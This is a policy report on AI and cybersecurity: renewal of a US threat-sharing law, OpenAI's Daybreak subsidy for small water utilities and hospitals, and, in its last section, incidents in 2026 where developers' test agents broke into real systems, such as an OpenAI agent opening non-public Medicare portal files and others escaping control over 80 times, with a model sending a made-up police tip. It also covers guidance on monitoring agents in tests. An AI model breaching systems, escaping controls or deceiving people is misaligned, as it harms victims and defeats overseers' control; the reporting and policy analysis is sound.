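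Daniel also thought that the uncertainty might have discouraged companies from starting to share or from sharing more. Surveys of existing members would miss the companies that decided not to start. AI developers are more exposed to this deterrent than banks, which have exchanged threat data for decades. A developer setting up its first regular channel to the government in late 2026 has to ask its lawyers to approve an arrangement whose legal basis may expire within weeks.

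Other changes probably matter more to a small utility. Daniel said CISA now sends fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. A legally protected report doesn't help a waterworks if nobody at the agency has time to turn it into a warning.

### The Accountability Office's study

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026, is a broader study of how attackers and defenders use AI. The auditors reviewed documents and research, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They found that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster, more precise and easier to carry out at scale. In one example from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step.

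According to the study, generative AI also helps defenders find vulnerabilities in source code and search large amounts of network data. But defenders have no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a model is at attack or defence. The experts also mentioned cost, a shortage of AI skills and difficulty fitting the new tools into existing systems. Several named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges.

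The GAO lists 16 policy options, which it calls a menu of alternatives, so they carry less weight than its formal recommendations to agencies. They include improving the sharing of threat information, expanding environments for testing AI, applying basic security practices better, and requiring a person's approval before an AI system takes consequential security actions. The GAO also suggests keeping a predictable fallback, such as a manual procedure, for critical security functions in case an AI tool fails.

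According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts thought uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. They also found AI-specific threats difficult to report under a law written before generative AI. The GAO's option on sharing includes long-term liability protection, but Bureaucracy Times points out that the study does not mention the existing law's expiry, which was due three weeks later. The experts' judgement about why companies hesitate supports the case for renewal, but it does not measure how much less they share.

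### The proposed extension to 2035

The House has approved an annual defence bill that would, in Section 1706, keep the law in force through 2035. According to MeriTalk (2026), the section would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures for sharing, and address AI that organisations use strictly for cybersecurity. The government would have to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time and to give technical help to organisations that ask for it. Congress would still have to widen the definition of a threat indicator or write a separate rule to protect the results of model tests, because a definition of AI would not in itself protect them.

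Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that the House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, Democrats had blocked the Senate from opening debate on its own version. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, neither of which relates to sharing threat data.

On 1 November, 35 business associations asked the leaders of the armed services committees to keep section 1706 in the final bill. Their members include banks, electricity companies, telecoms providers, hospitals and water utilities. The associations argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that the speed at which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides. The claim about AI is fairly well supported, but the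 claim about legal certainty is harder to reconcile with Daniel's experience. The associations' members would also benefit from protection against lawsuits whether or not it made them share information faster.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, is the chamber's main opponent of a long renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint stems from the Biden administration, when CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency with the same initials. The accusation has some merit, since the law concerns data about cyberattacks rather than the moderation of posts. But a senator can reasonably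 demand an unrelated change in return for his support, as senators often do.

As of 23 November, Congress had not extended the law beyond 11 December. A Congress with a Democratic majority takes office in January, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. Paul would lose his committee chairmanship if Democrats control the Senate. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, has co-sponsored his bill to extend the law for ten years without other changes.

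Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the present text, to give Congress time to update the law for AI. This looks better than a ten-year extension, which would remove most of the pressure on Congress to decide how the law should treat distillation attacks and test results. The existing definitions cover flaws and attackers' addresses well enough for the update to wait a few years.

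## Daybreak for America: reaching water systems, hospitals and small utilities

The 2015 law makes it safer to warn a water utility, but its staff still have to act on the warning. In July 2026, attackers with suspected links to Iran hit drinking water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states. They locked many operators out of their networks and caused several temporary water shutoffs, Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. On 3 September it announced a programme a thousand times as large, the American part of which is called Daybreak for America. The programme subsidises small operators' access to AI models, but most of these operators do not have the staff to use them.

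### What OpenAI offers, and to whom

Daybreak, which OpenAI launched earlier in 2026, gives vetted security teams access to models that refuse fewer of their requests. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to widen that access. Priority goes to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The list doesn't name hospitals, but many are nonprofits or belong to local governments. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's information sharing and analysis center, told Cybersecurity Dive that the subsidy could help hospitals at the "last mile".

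OpenAI says in one place that the $1 billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it is all "subsidized Daybreak access", which OpenAI wants users to consume within six months, or by about March 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) treats it as credit against OpenAI's own products. The difference matters to a small utility, which probably needs training more than credit. Splitting the money equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States would give each one $20,000, but banks, towns and other countries will also draw on it.

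Approved users get one of two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general models, initially GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, which can also show that a flaw is exploitable, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Removing them appears less risky than it sounds. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test using requests such as those for working exploits and ways around a login. The ordinary version of the model answered 1.5% of them and Blue about 2%, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, answered 57.3%. Blue therefore gives users little help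 with writing attacks, but water utilities seldom need such help.

OpenAI assesses each application on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an earlier version of the rules, said OpenAI might ask organisations about their cybersecurity capabilities, and a utility without security staff would have little to report. Successful applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts with measures such as hardware keys, accept monitoring and sign legal undertakings.

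Publicly owned utilities may have an easier route. A week after the launch, OpenAI said it would approve all verified government bodies, including state, local and tribal ones, for Blue at half the commercial price. Red stays at full price. A town-owned waterworks would presumably qualify, but a private company or rural cooperative would have to apply for credits. OpenAI warns on the form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying does not guarantee funding, access or any particular timeline.

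### The pilot and the results so far

A six-month pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is the part of the programme best suited to small operators. MS-ISAC, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, and its members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. Participants in the pilot use OpenAI's models to find, confirm and rank weaknesses, and they get training and hands-on help with fixing them.

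The Center for Internet Security (2026) said the pilot would include organisations of different sizes, regions and levels of security, and promised to share guidance and lessons with others afterwards. That mix should make the lessons more useful than those from a trial with large cities alone. But OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group. If the pilot began at the announcement, it will end in about March, when OpenAI expects the subsidy to run out. A utility that waits for the lessons before applying could miss the credits.

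On the day of the launch, OpenAI's partners also announced more than 35 products and services that use the Daybreak models. Security companies can build the models into products or into services they run for customers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Customers then don't have to learn to direct a model themselves. However, OpenAI describes these as products for enterprises, and a utility that has never bought a security product cannot benefit from improvements to such products.

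Enrolment figures provide little information about small operators. OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces at the launch, but these were users of the existing service, such as cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and police. It also held a meeting for utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half the American population, though Help Net Security pointed out that this figure measures attendance.

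The most specific results come from Europe. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and that fixes have been released for all four. ENISA and the EU institutions' own response team also reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95%, or about 84. Poland's response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

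These results are credible because outsiders checked them. But CERT Polska's researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems, so their success is weak evidence that a utility without researchers could do the same. OpenAI named no American utility in that account. It said the teams it helped after the July attacks reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed fixes while the water kept running, but it gave no numbers for this work and did not say how many team members were the utilities' own staff.

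### One technician with a model

Suppose the imagined utility, which serves 4,000 people and has one technician, gets Daybreak Blue for free. Its remote-access program still has the login flaw.

**Listing the equipment.** The technician first needs a list of the utility's equipment. Small utilities often don't know what they are running, according to a Scientific American interview about the volunteers who help them. A model can compile the list from old invoices and photographs of labels, but the technician has to drive to every pumping station to take the photographs, and he may find a modem that a contractor left there ten years ago.

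**Scanning safely.** Some old pump controllers freeze when they receive unexpected messages, so letting a program send test messages to every device, as he could on an office network, could interrupt the water supply. It is safer to start by giving the model his list and copies of the devices' settings, and asking which devices have known flaws or default passwords. He can wait to test live controllers until he is ready to run the pumps by hand.

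**Judging the findings.** The model reports 40 possible problems. It can explain and provisionally rank them, but its data may not show that the login page is open to the internet, or that a controller on the list has been unplugged since 2019. He has to check these facts himself.

OpenAI advertises that its models can develop and test fixes. The technician can't use them to fix the remote-access program because he doesn't have its source code. He has to report the flaw to the maker and wait for a patch. In the meantime, he can block outside access to the login page, perhaps with the model's help, and do without remote control of the pumps.

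When the patch arrives, he still has to schedule downtime to install it and plan how to restore the old version if the new one fails.

In a hypothetical case, a technician has 40 findings that each take half an hour to judge, and five of them need four hours of work each on the equipment. The whole job takes 40 hours, or ten weeks if the technician can spare four hours a week. If the model halved the time for judging, the job would take 30 hours, or seven and a half weeks. That saving is worthwhile, but the equipment work would still take 20 hours, and compiling the list of findings would add more time.

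This technician's situation is fairly typical. In a 2024 survey, 80% of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told the site that a city or county office may have just one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says access is useful only with training and support.

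### Direct access, managed services and upstream fixes

A model can help this utility without the technician using it himself. A security company can run the tools for him, or the maker of his software can fix flaws before he hears of them.

| Route | What the technician has to do | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to a model | Apply, learn the tool, check its findings and act on them | Flaws in bought software, until the maker fixes them |
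| Managed service | Let the company monitor his systems, and answer when it calls | Most work on pumps and other physical equipment |
| Upstream fix by the software maker | Install the update | Weak passwords, exposed login pages and products that nobody has examined |

In August, DEF CON Franklin announced that it would pay five companies to protect water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities. The project is run by DEF CON, a hacker conference, and a policy institute at the University of Chicago. The companies provide managed detection and response, which means they watch a customer's computers day and night for signs of a break-in and help to stop one. Utilities this small make up about 91% of community water systems. Most have no security chief, no operations centre and no budget for either, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

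The five companies will exchange threat information and pass their findings to the National Rural Water Association, which acts as the national hub. If one company sees an attack on a waterworks in Ohio, the others should be able to look for the same kind of attack in their own customers' networks. The plan builds on two years of fieldwork in which DEF CON Franklin recruited nearly 450 volunteer experts to help utilities. These volunteers can fix basic weaknesses, but they have other jobs and cannot watch a network every night.

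The monitoring should be effective against tools like ARTEX, which generate a lot of detectable activity. The project's main weakness is that it depends on philanthropic grants. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reports that the founder thinks the federal government ultimately needs to step in. A monitoring company also cannot visit the site. If it detects an intruder overnight, it can cut off an office laptop remotely, but someone local has to take over the pumps.

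Upstream fixes require the least from the technician. CERT Polska's work helps every MikroTik router owner who installs the update, even those who have never heard of Daybreak. Project Glasswing relies on the same effect. OpenAI's decision to include open-source maintainers in the subsidy therefore helps small utilities too. But an upstream fix doesn't help an owner who never installs it, or one whose pump controller was made by a company that has gone out of business.

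For a utility with one technician, a managed service and upstream fixes look better than direct access to the models. The models would be more useful to organisations that can work for many utilities at once, such as a state agency or a rural water association. A small expert team could use the same method to review the settings of fifty waterworks and send each technician a list of the three most urgent changes. The MS-ISAC pilot could test this arrangement.

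Texas is trying something similar with Project Watershed 250, in which the state and the White House are giving water utilities six months of free AI tools, mock attacks and help from private experts, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*. Because experts come with the tools, the project is more likely than credits alone to get flaws fixed. The utilities' technicians will still have to keep up the work after the experts leave.

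### What governments have added

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 also gave CISA until 2 July to issue directives and guidance for several purposes. One was to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register.

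CISA's June directive on patching binds only federal agencies, and CISA does not appear to have announced a programme that gives rural hospitals or local utilities a frontier model. The order's wording is broad enough that CISA could argue that its free network scans, which it offered long before the order, already facilitate access to tools. The order provides no money of its own and depends on what Congress appropriates.

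Section 2(e) gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. That could help a university or a start-up, but a waterworks that wants to replace a twenty-year-old controller would not qualify, because it is not developing such a tool.

Federal support for the MS-ISAC ended on 30 September 2025, when CISA let its agreement with the Center for Internet Security expire. CISA moved to what it called a new model of grants, free tools and expert advice. The grants include the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program and a similar one for tribes, according to *CISA strengthens commitment to SLTT governments*. A spokesperson for the centre told StateScoop that the MS-ISAC had provided services that the federal government did not, and that cuts would leave local governments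 open to foreign attackers. The centre has an interest in saying so, but a utility does need more spare staff to find and apply for a grant than to receive a warning by email.

OpenAI's pilot fills only part of this gap. The company is giving an initial group access, training and help, but neither OpenAI nor the centre has said that OpenAI will pay for the MS-ISAC's ordinary work of sending threat warnings and helping after break-ins.

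Other federal money has also missed the smallest systems. In August 2025, DEF CON Franklin complained that a new $9 million cybersecurity grant from the Environmental Protection Agency was only for water systems serving more than 10,000 people, according to a copy of its posts on Lightnews. Electric utilities have fared somewhat better. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, runs an assessment programme that the Energy Department pays for. It examines both office computers and the equipment that runs the grid, S&P Global (2026) reports. An assessment only identifies problems, but any later work has to start from the list of equipment and weaknesses it provides.

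Michael Coe, the association's vice president for security, said utilities and the government would have to be able to fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. CSIS concludes that Congress should appropriate money for vulnerable groups, including local utilities.

California and Texas were the first to join a $15 million Anthropic programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 in credits, and that those responsible for power, water or transit may get more. If every recipient got $100,000, the $15 million would cover 150. Like OpenAI's subsidy, the credits are for the developer's own models and cannot pay for a technician or a new controller.

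### The August letter and the developers' motives

A week before its announcement, OpenAI had joined other organisations in calling for such help in an open letter dated 27 August. They warned that defenders had a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put critical public services at severe risk. According to OpenAI, more than 150 organisations from cybersecurity, technology, infrastructure, finance and AI backed the letter. Among other things, they asked frontier developers to provide responsible access to their models and support in using them, especially for critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the companies also wanted the American authorities to intervene.

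OpenAI could meet the request to developers within a week because it had helped to write it. OpenAI's involvement does not make the request wrong, since only a developer can give away access to its models. OpenAI's promise also includes a figure and a deadline, so outsiders will be able to ask in March how much of the $1 billion small operators used.

The company had been making the commercial case since April, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, spoke at an event for federal officials. He said that releasing a widely available model with strong safeguards, alongside a more permissive one for vetted defenders, would let local water utilities use advanced AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Utilities and local governments are slow to change suppliers, so free credits now could bring OpenAI steady customers later. The credits also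 cost OpenAI less than their face value, as Anthropic's credits do for Anthropic.

Reputation must have played a part too. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that summer because its own models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a programme to protect drinking water would have been welcome publicity. A third motive, probably a sincere one, is to prevent attacks. If attackers used AI to shut down water supplies in several states, developers would face public anger and strict new laws, even if the attackers had used a downloaded Chinese model. These motives give OpenAI more reason to hand out access quickly than to stay with a small waterworks for the years it may take to replace old equipment.

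### Cost, dependence and network data

Operators reasonably ask what happens when the credits run out. NATO's communications agency, which uses up to 300 billion tokens a month through Daybreak, is still working out the economics. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said wider use would help it optimise costs and "evaluate competing solutions", according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). A utility with one technician does not have the staff to make such comparisons.

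Small utilities may be able to afford the model itself. In UK AISI's hardest simulation, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If OpenAI's prices stayed similar, a utility that paid for one job of that size each month would spend about $2,000 a year, or half that with the government discount. Reviewing a small network's settings is a different task and could cost more or less. But the technician's time is probably the larger expense. If each monthly job created 40 hours of work, the utility would have to hire someone.

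The risk of depending on a supplier is harder to estimate. A government order could cut off access to a model overnight, as happened to Anthropic's in June. OpenAI monitors Daybreak accounts and restricts them to approved uses, so it could suspend an account whose scans resembled an attack. A utility can limit the disruption by keeping its equipment list, settings and procedures in ordinary files that another model or a person can read.

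Operators may worry most about the data they have to give the AI model. To get useful advice, the technician has to describe his network, including its old devices, open login pages and missing patches, and an attacker would want the same description. OpenAI evidently sees the danger, since it tells applicants not to put vulnerabilities or confidential details in the application form. The technician can leave out passwords and replace internet addresses with labels, but he can't hide a pump controller's model and version if he wants to know about its flaws.

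Before sending OpenAI any files, the utility should find out how long the company keeps them, who can read them and whether the company would tell it about a break-in. A large bank can negotiate these terms on its own, but small utilities would do better to negotiate together, through the MS-ISAC or their state. The pilot is a good opportunity to write a standard contract for them.

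## When developers' own test agents broke into real systems

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into the systems of real organisations during training or testing. Developers often train and test new agents without the safeguards that customers' versions have. One OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's security team had known about the break-in for at least three weeks when the company promised $1 billion on 3 September 2026 to help defend public services. OpenAI told the agency that runs the site a week after making that promise.

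Governments depend on developers to report incidents that can be seen only in the developers' own records. Reporting an outside attacker, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, makes a company look vigilant, but reporting a break-in by its own agent is embarrassing and may get it sued. Break-ins by developers' own agents are therefore a harder test of whether developers will report incidents promptly.

### The Medicare breach

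Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC), an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

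OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It began reviewing old training and test runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

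The email came 84 days after the breach by the dates usually given, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

The government then lost more time. Services Australia staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Some officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The news was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

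OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a public inbox. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

### The October hearing and the government's response

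OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell.

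Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. If so, the government depended on the company that caused the breach to learn of it.

OpenAI has improved since the summer. Kwon said it now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. This allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI was also searching its records back to November 2025, which cost more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian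 government websites.

Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. They also conceded that reporting was still voluntary, according to a Reuters report carried by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach's direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

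The announcement made these plans sound more settled than they are. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian article, says the review recommended only that the government *consider* compulsory reporting. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027 and has not said how many days a company would have to report an incident. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

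### How quickly the other developers spoke up

The public record of the other incidents is less complete. A dash in the table means the company does not appear to have published that date.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | — | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
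| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| An outside company (Meta) | — | — | — | By 8 August |
| Three companies (Google) | May | — | — | Confirmed about four months later |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their records afterwards, so the announcement apparently led to the discovery of several other incidents. If Hugging Face had not noticed or announced the attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

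Developers don't find every incident quickly when they search old records. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company missed it for 72 days, until about 28 September. Anthropic had disclosed other incidents two months earlier. The example comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company. He counted roughly 30 incidents that the four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party, and thought the true number was over 80.

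OpenAI alone may account for that many. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the company told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly. The figure counts losses of control, which may not all be break-ins, since an agent can escape its limits without reaching anyone else's system.

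None of the incidents made public so far appears to have interrupted an essential service. That is partly luck, since an agent only looking for information could accidentally freeze an old pump controller and cut off a town's water.

### Which duties to report applied

Developers and American agencies have many ways to exchange information, but few of them oblige a developer to report a particular incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes sharing as a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and reporting as a formal notice of a qualifying incident to a designated authority. A developer whose own agent broke into a real system would owe a formal notice only if a law required one.

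| Rule | Who must report what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law of 2022 on critical infrastructure | Operators that suffer a serious cyber incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom (proposed) | CISA was still drafting the rule in March 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: "critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
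| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers: safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk: serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Australian law | No duty on AI developers | None | Bill planned for 2027 |

None of these rules clearly required a developer to report the break-ins of 2026. The American law of 2022 requires the operator that suffers an attack to report it, not whoever caused it. That makes sense for attacks by criminals, who are unlikely to report themselves, but Services Australia's experience suggests that a victim may not report an attack because it hasn't noticed it. CISA announced public meetings on the rule for March 2026, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. Even a finished rule would not close this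 gap unless CISA could extend the duty to developers.

California's law applies to developers, but its threshold for a critical safety incident is high. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists the main kinds: theft of or tampering with a model that causes death, injury or property damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

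Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. By the same reasoning, an agent could probably read a waterworks' files and map its network without creating a duty to report, as long as nobody got hurt.

If the Medicare breach had qualified, the 15 days would have started on 12 August at the latest, so OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Canberra. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. State officials may pass such reports to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The law's reporting duty doesn't require the developer to tell the organisation that the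 agent broke into.

The European rules probably didn't apply either. The AI Act counts serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, but reading some files on a statistics portal is much less severe. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when these break-ins happened. Developers of models it does cover must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which the EU's voluntary code of practice defines as two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

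OpenAI now wants California to widen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In 2024 the company opposed a broader California bill, which the governor vetoed. The new proposal would cover the Medicare breach and most of the other known incidents, but its published wording doesn't mention telling the victim. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents (Ziosi, 2026).

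### The October guidance on test environments

On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. CyberScoop called the document the government's most detailed advice so far on securing test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The agencies want developers to assume that an agent will find any weakness in its test environment. In general terms, they recommend that developers:

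- give agents only the access a task needs, and monitor what they do;
- have people as well as AI systems check the controls, and bring in independent auditors;
- stop affected agents quickly and preserve the evidence;
- restart only after confirming that the controls work and senior leaders accept the remaining risk;
- tell affected parties and the government.

Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because people cannot read so much data. The advice on human checks addresses this practice. Johnson also reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI use a small group of nonprofits, including METR, rather than established security firms for outside checks.

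The advice on reporting is the most useful part for infrastructure. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used a system to reach another one, and share timelines and transcripts with the people who have to clean up. After meeting any legal duties, they should voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about incidents and near misses, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies want developers to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, but they do not appear to have set a deadline in days for any of these notices.

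The Mitiga executive objects that the agencies wrote the document for developers and left out the victims. His company sells security services to such victims, but he is right that the document gives a hospital or utility little advice on recognising an intruding agent. He also points out that its definition of a control incident excludes cases where an outsider has tricked or tampered with the agent. A utility would suffer the same damage either way. But the advice on sharing transcripts would help victims considerably if developers followed it.

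Developers' response is hard to judge. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the document before publication, but no frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to all ten practices. OpenAI had already told the Australian inquiry that it would monitor tests in real time and notify victims immediately, which matches part of the advice. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That could influence developers more than the agencies' request, since a company that ignored the advice would have to explain why in court after an incident.

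### Trusting a partner that is also a source of risk

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 shows the problem most clearly. The company had already recorded the Medicare breach when it signed the August open letter on threats to public services and launched its programme to protect those services. There is no evidence that the people who wrote those announcements knew about the breach. But a government deciding whether to let OpenAI's models examine its networks would have wanted to know about it, and could have learned of it only from OpenAI.

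Governments still have good reason to work with developers. If they stopped, they would lose help that they cannot easily replace, and the test agents would still exist. UK AISI has had a similar accident in its own testing. A more sensible response is to require prompt notification in agreements that developers already want, such as government purchasing contracts or the terms for testing unreleased models. A contract can require notice within days without new legislation, but it protects only the organisations that are party to it.

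There is more dispute over whether the law should reward early disclosure or punish the underlying incident. The argument for rewarding disclosure is that developers control the evidence. If each admission brings a fine or a lawsuit, a company has good reason not to search its records and find incidents to admit. OpenAI's review costs more than $500,000 a day, and its findings mostly reflect badly on the company. Australia seems to accept this argument, since companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics.

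California's lawsuit against OpenAI could discourage other developers from looking for similar problems and disclosing them, because the complaint draws partly on the company's own disclosures. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

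California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about poor safeguards and misleading statements, not the act of disclosure. It began with the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had made public first. Bonta also says OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of other incidents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. If a prompt report brought complete immunity, a developer could keep running careless tests without paying for the harm.

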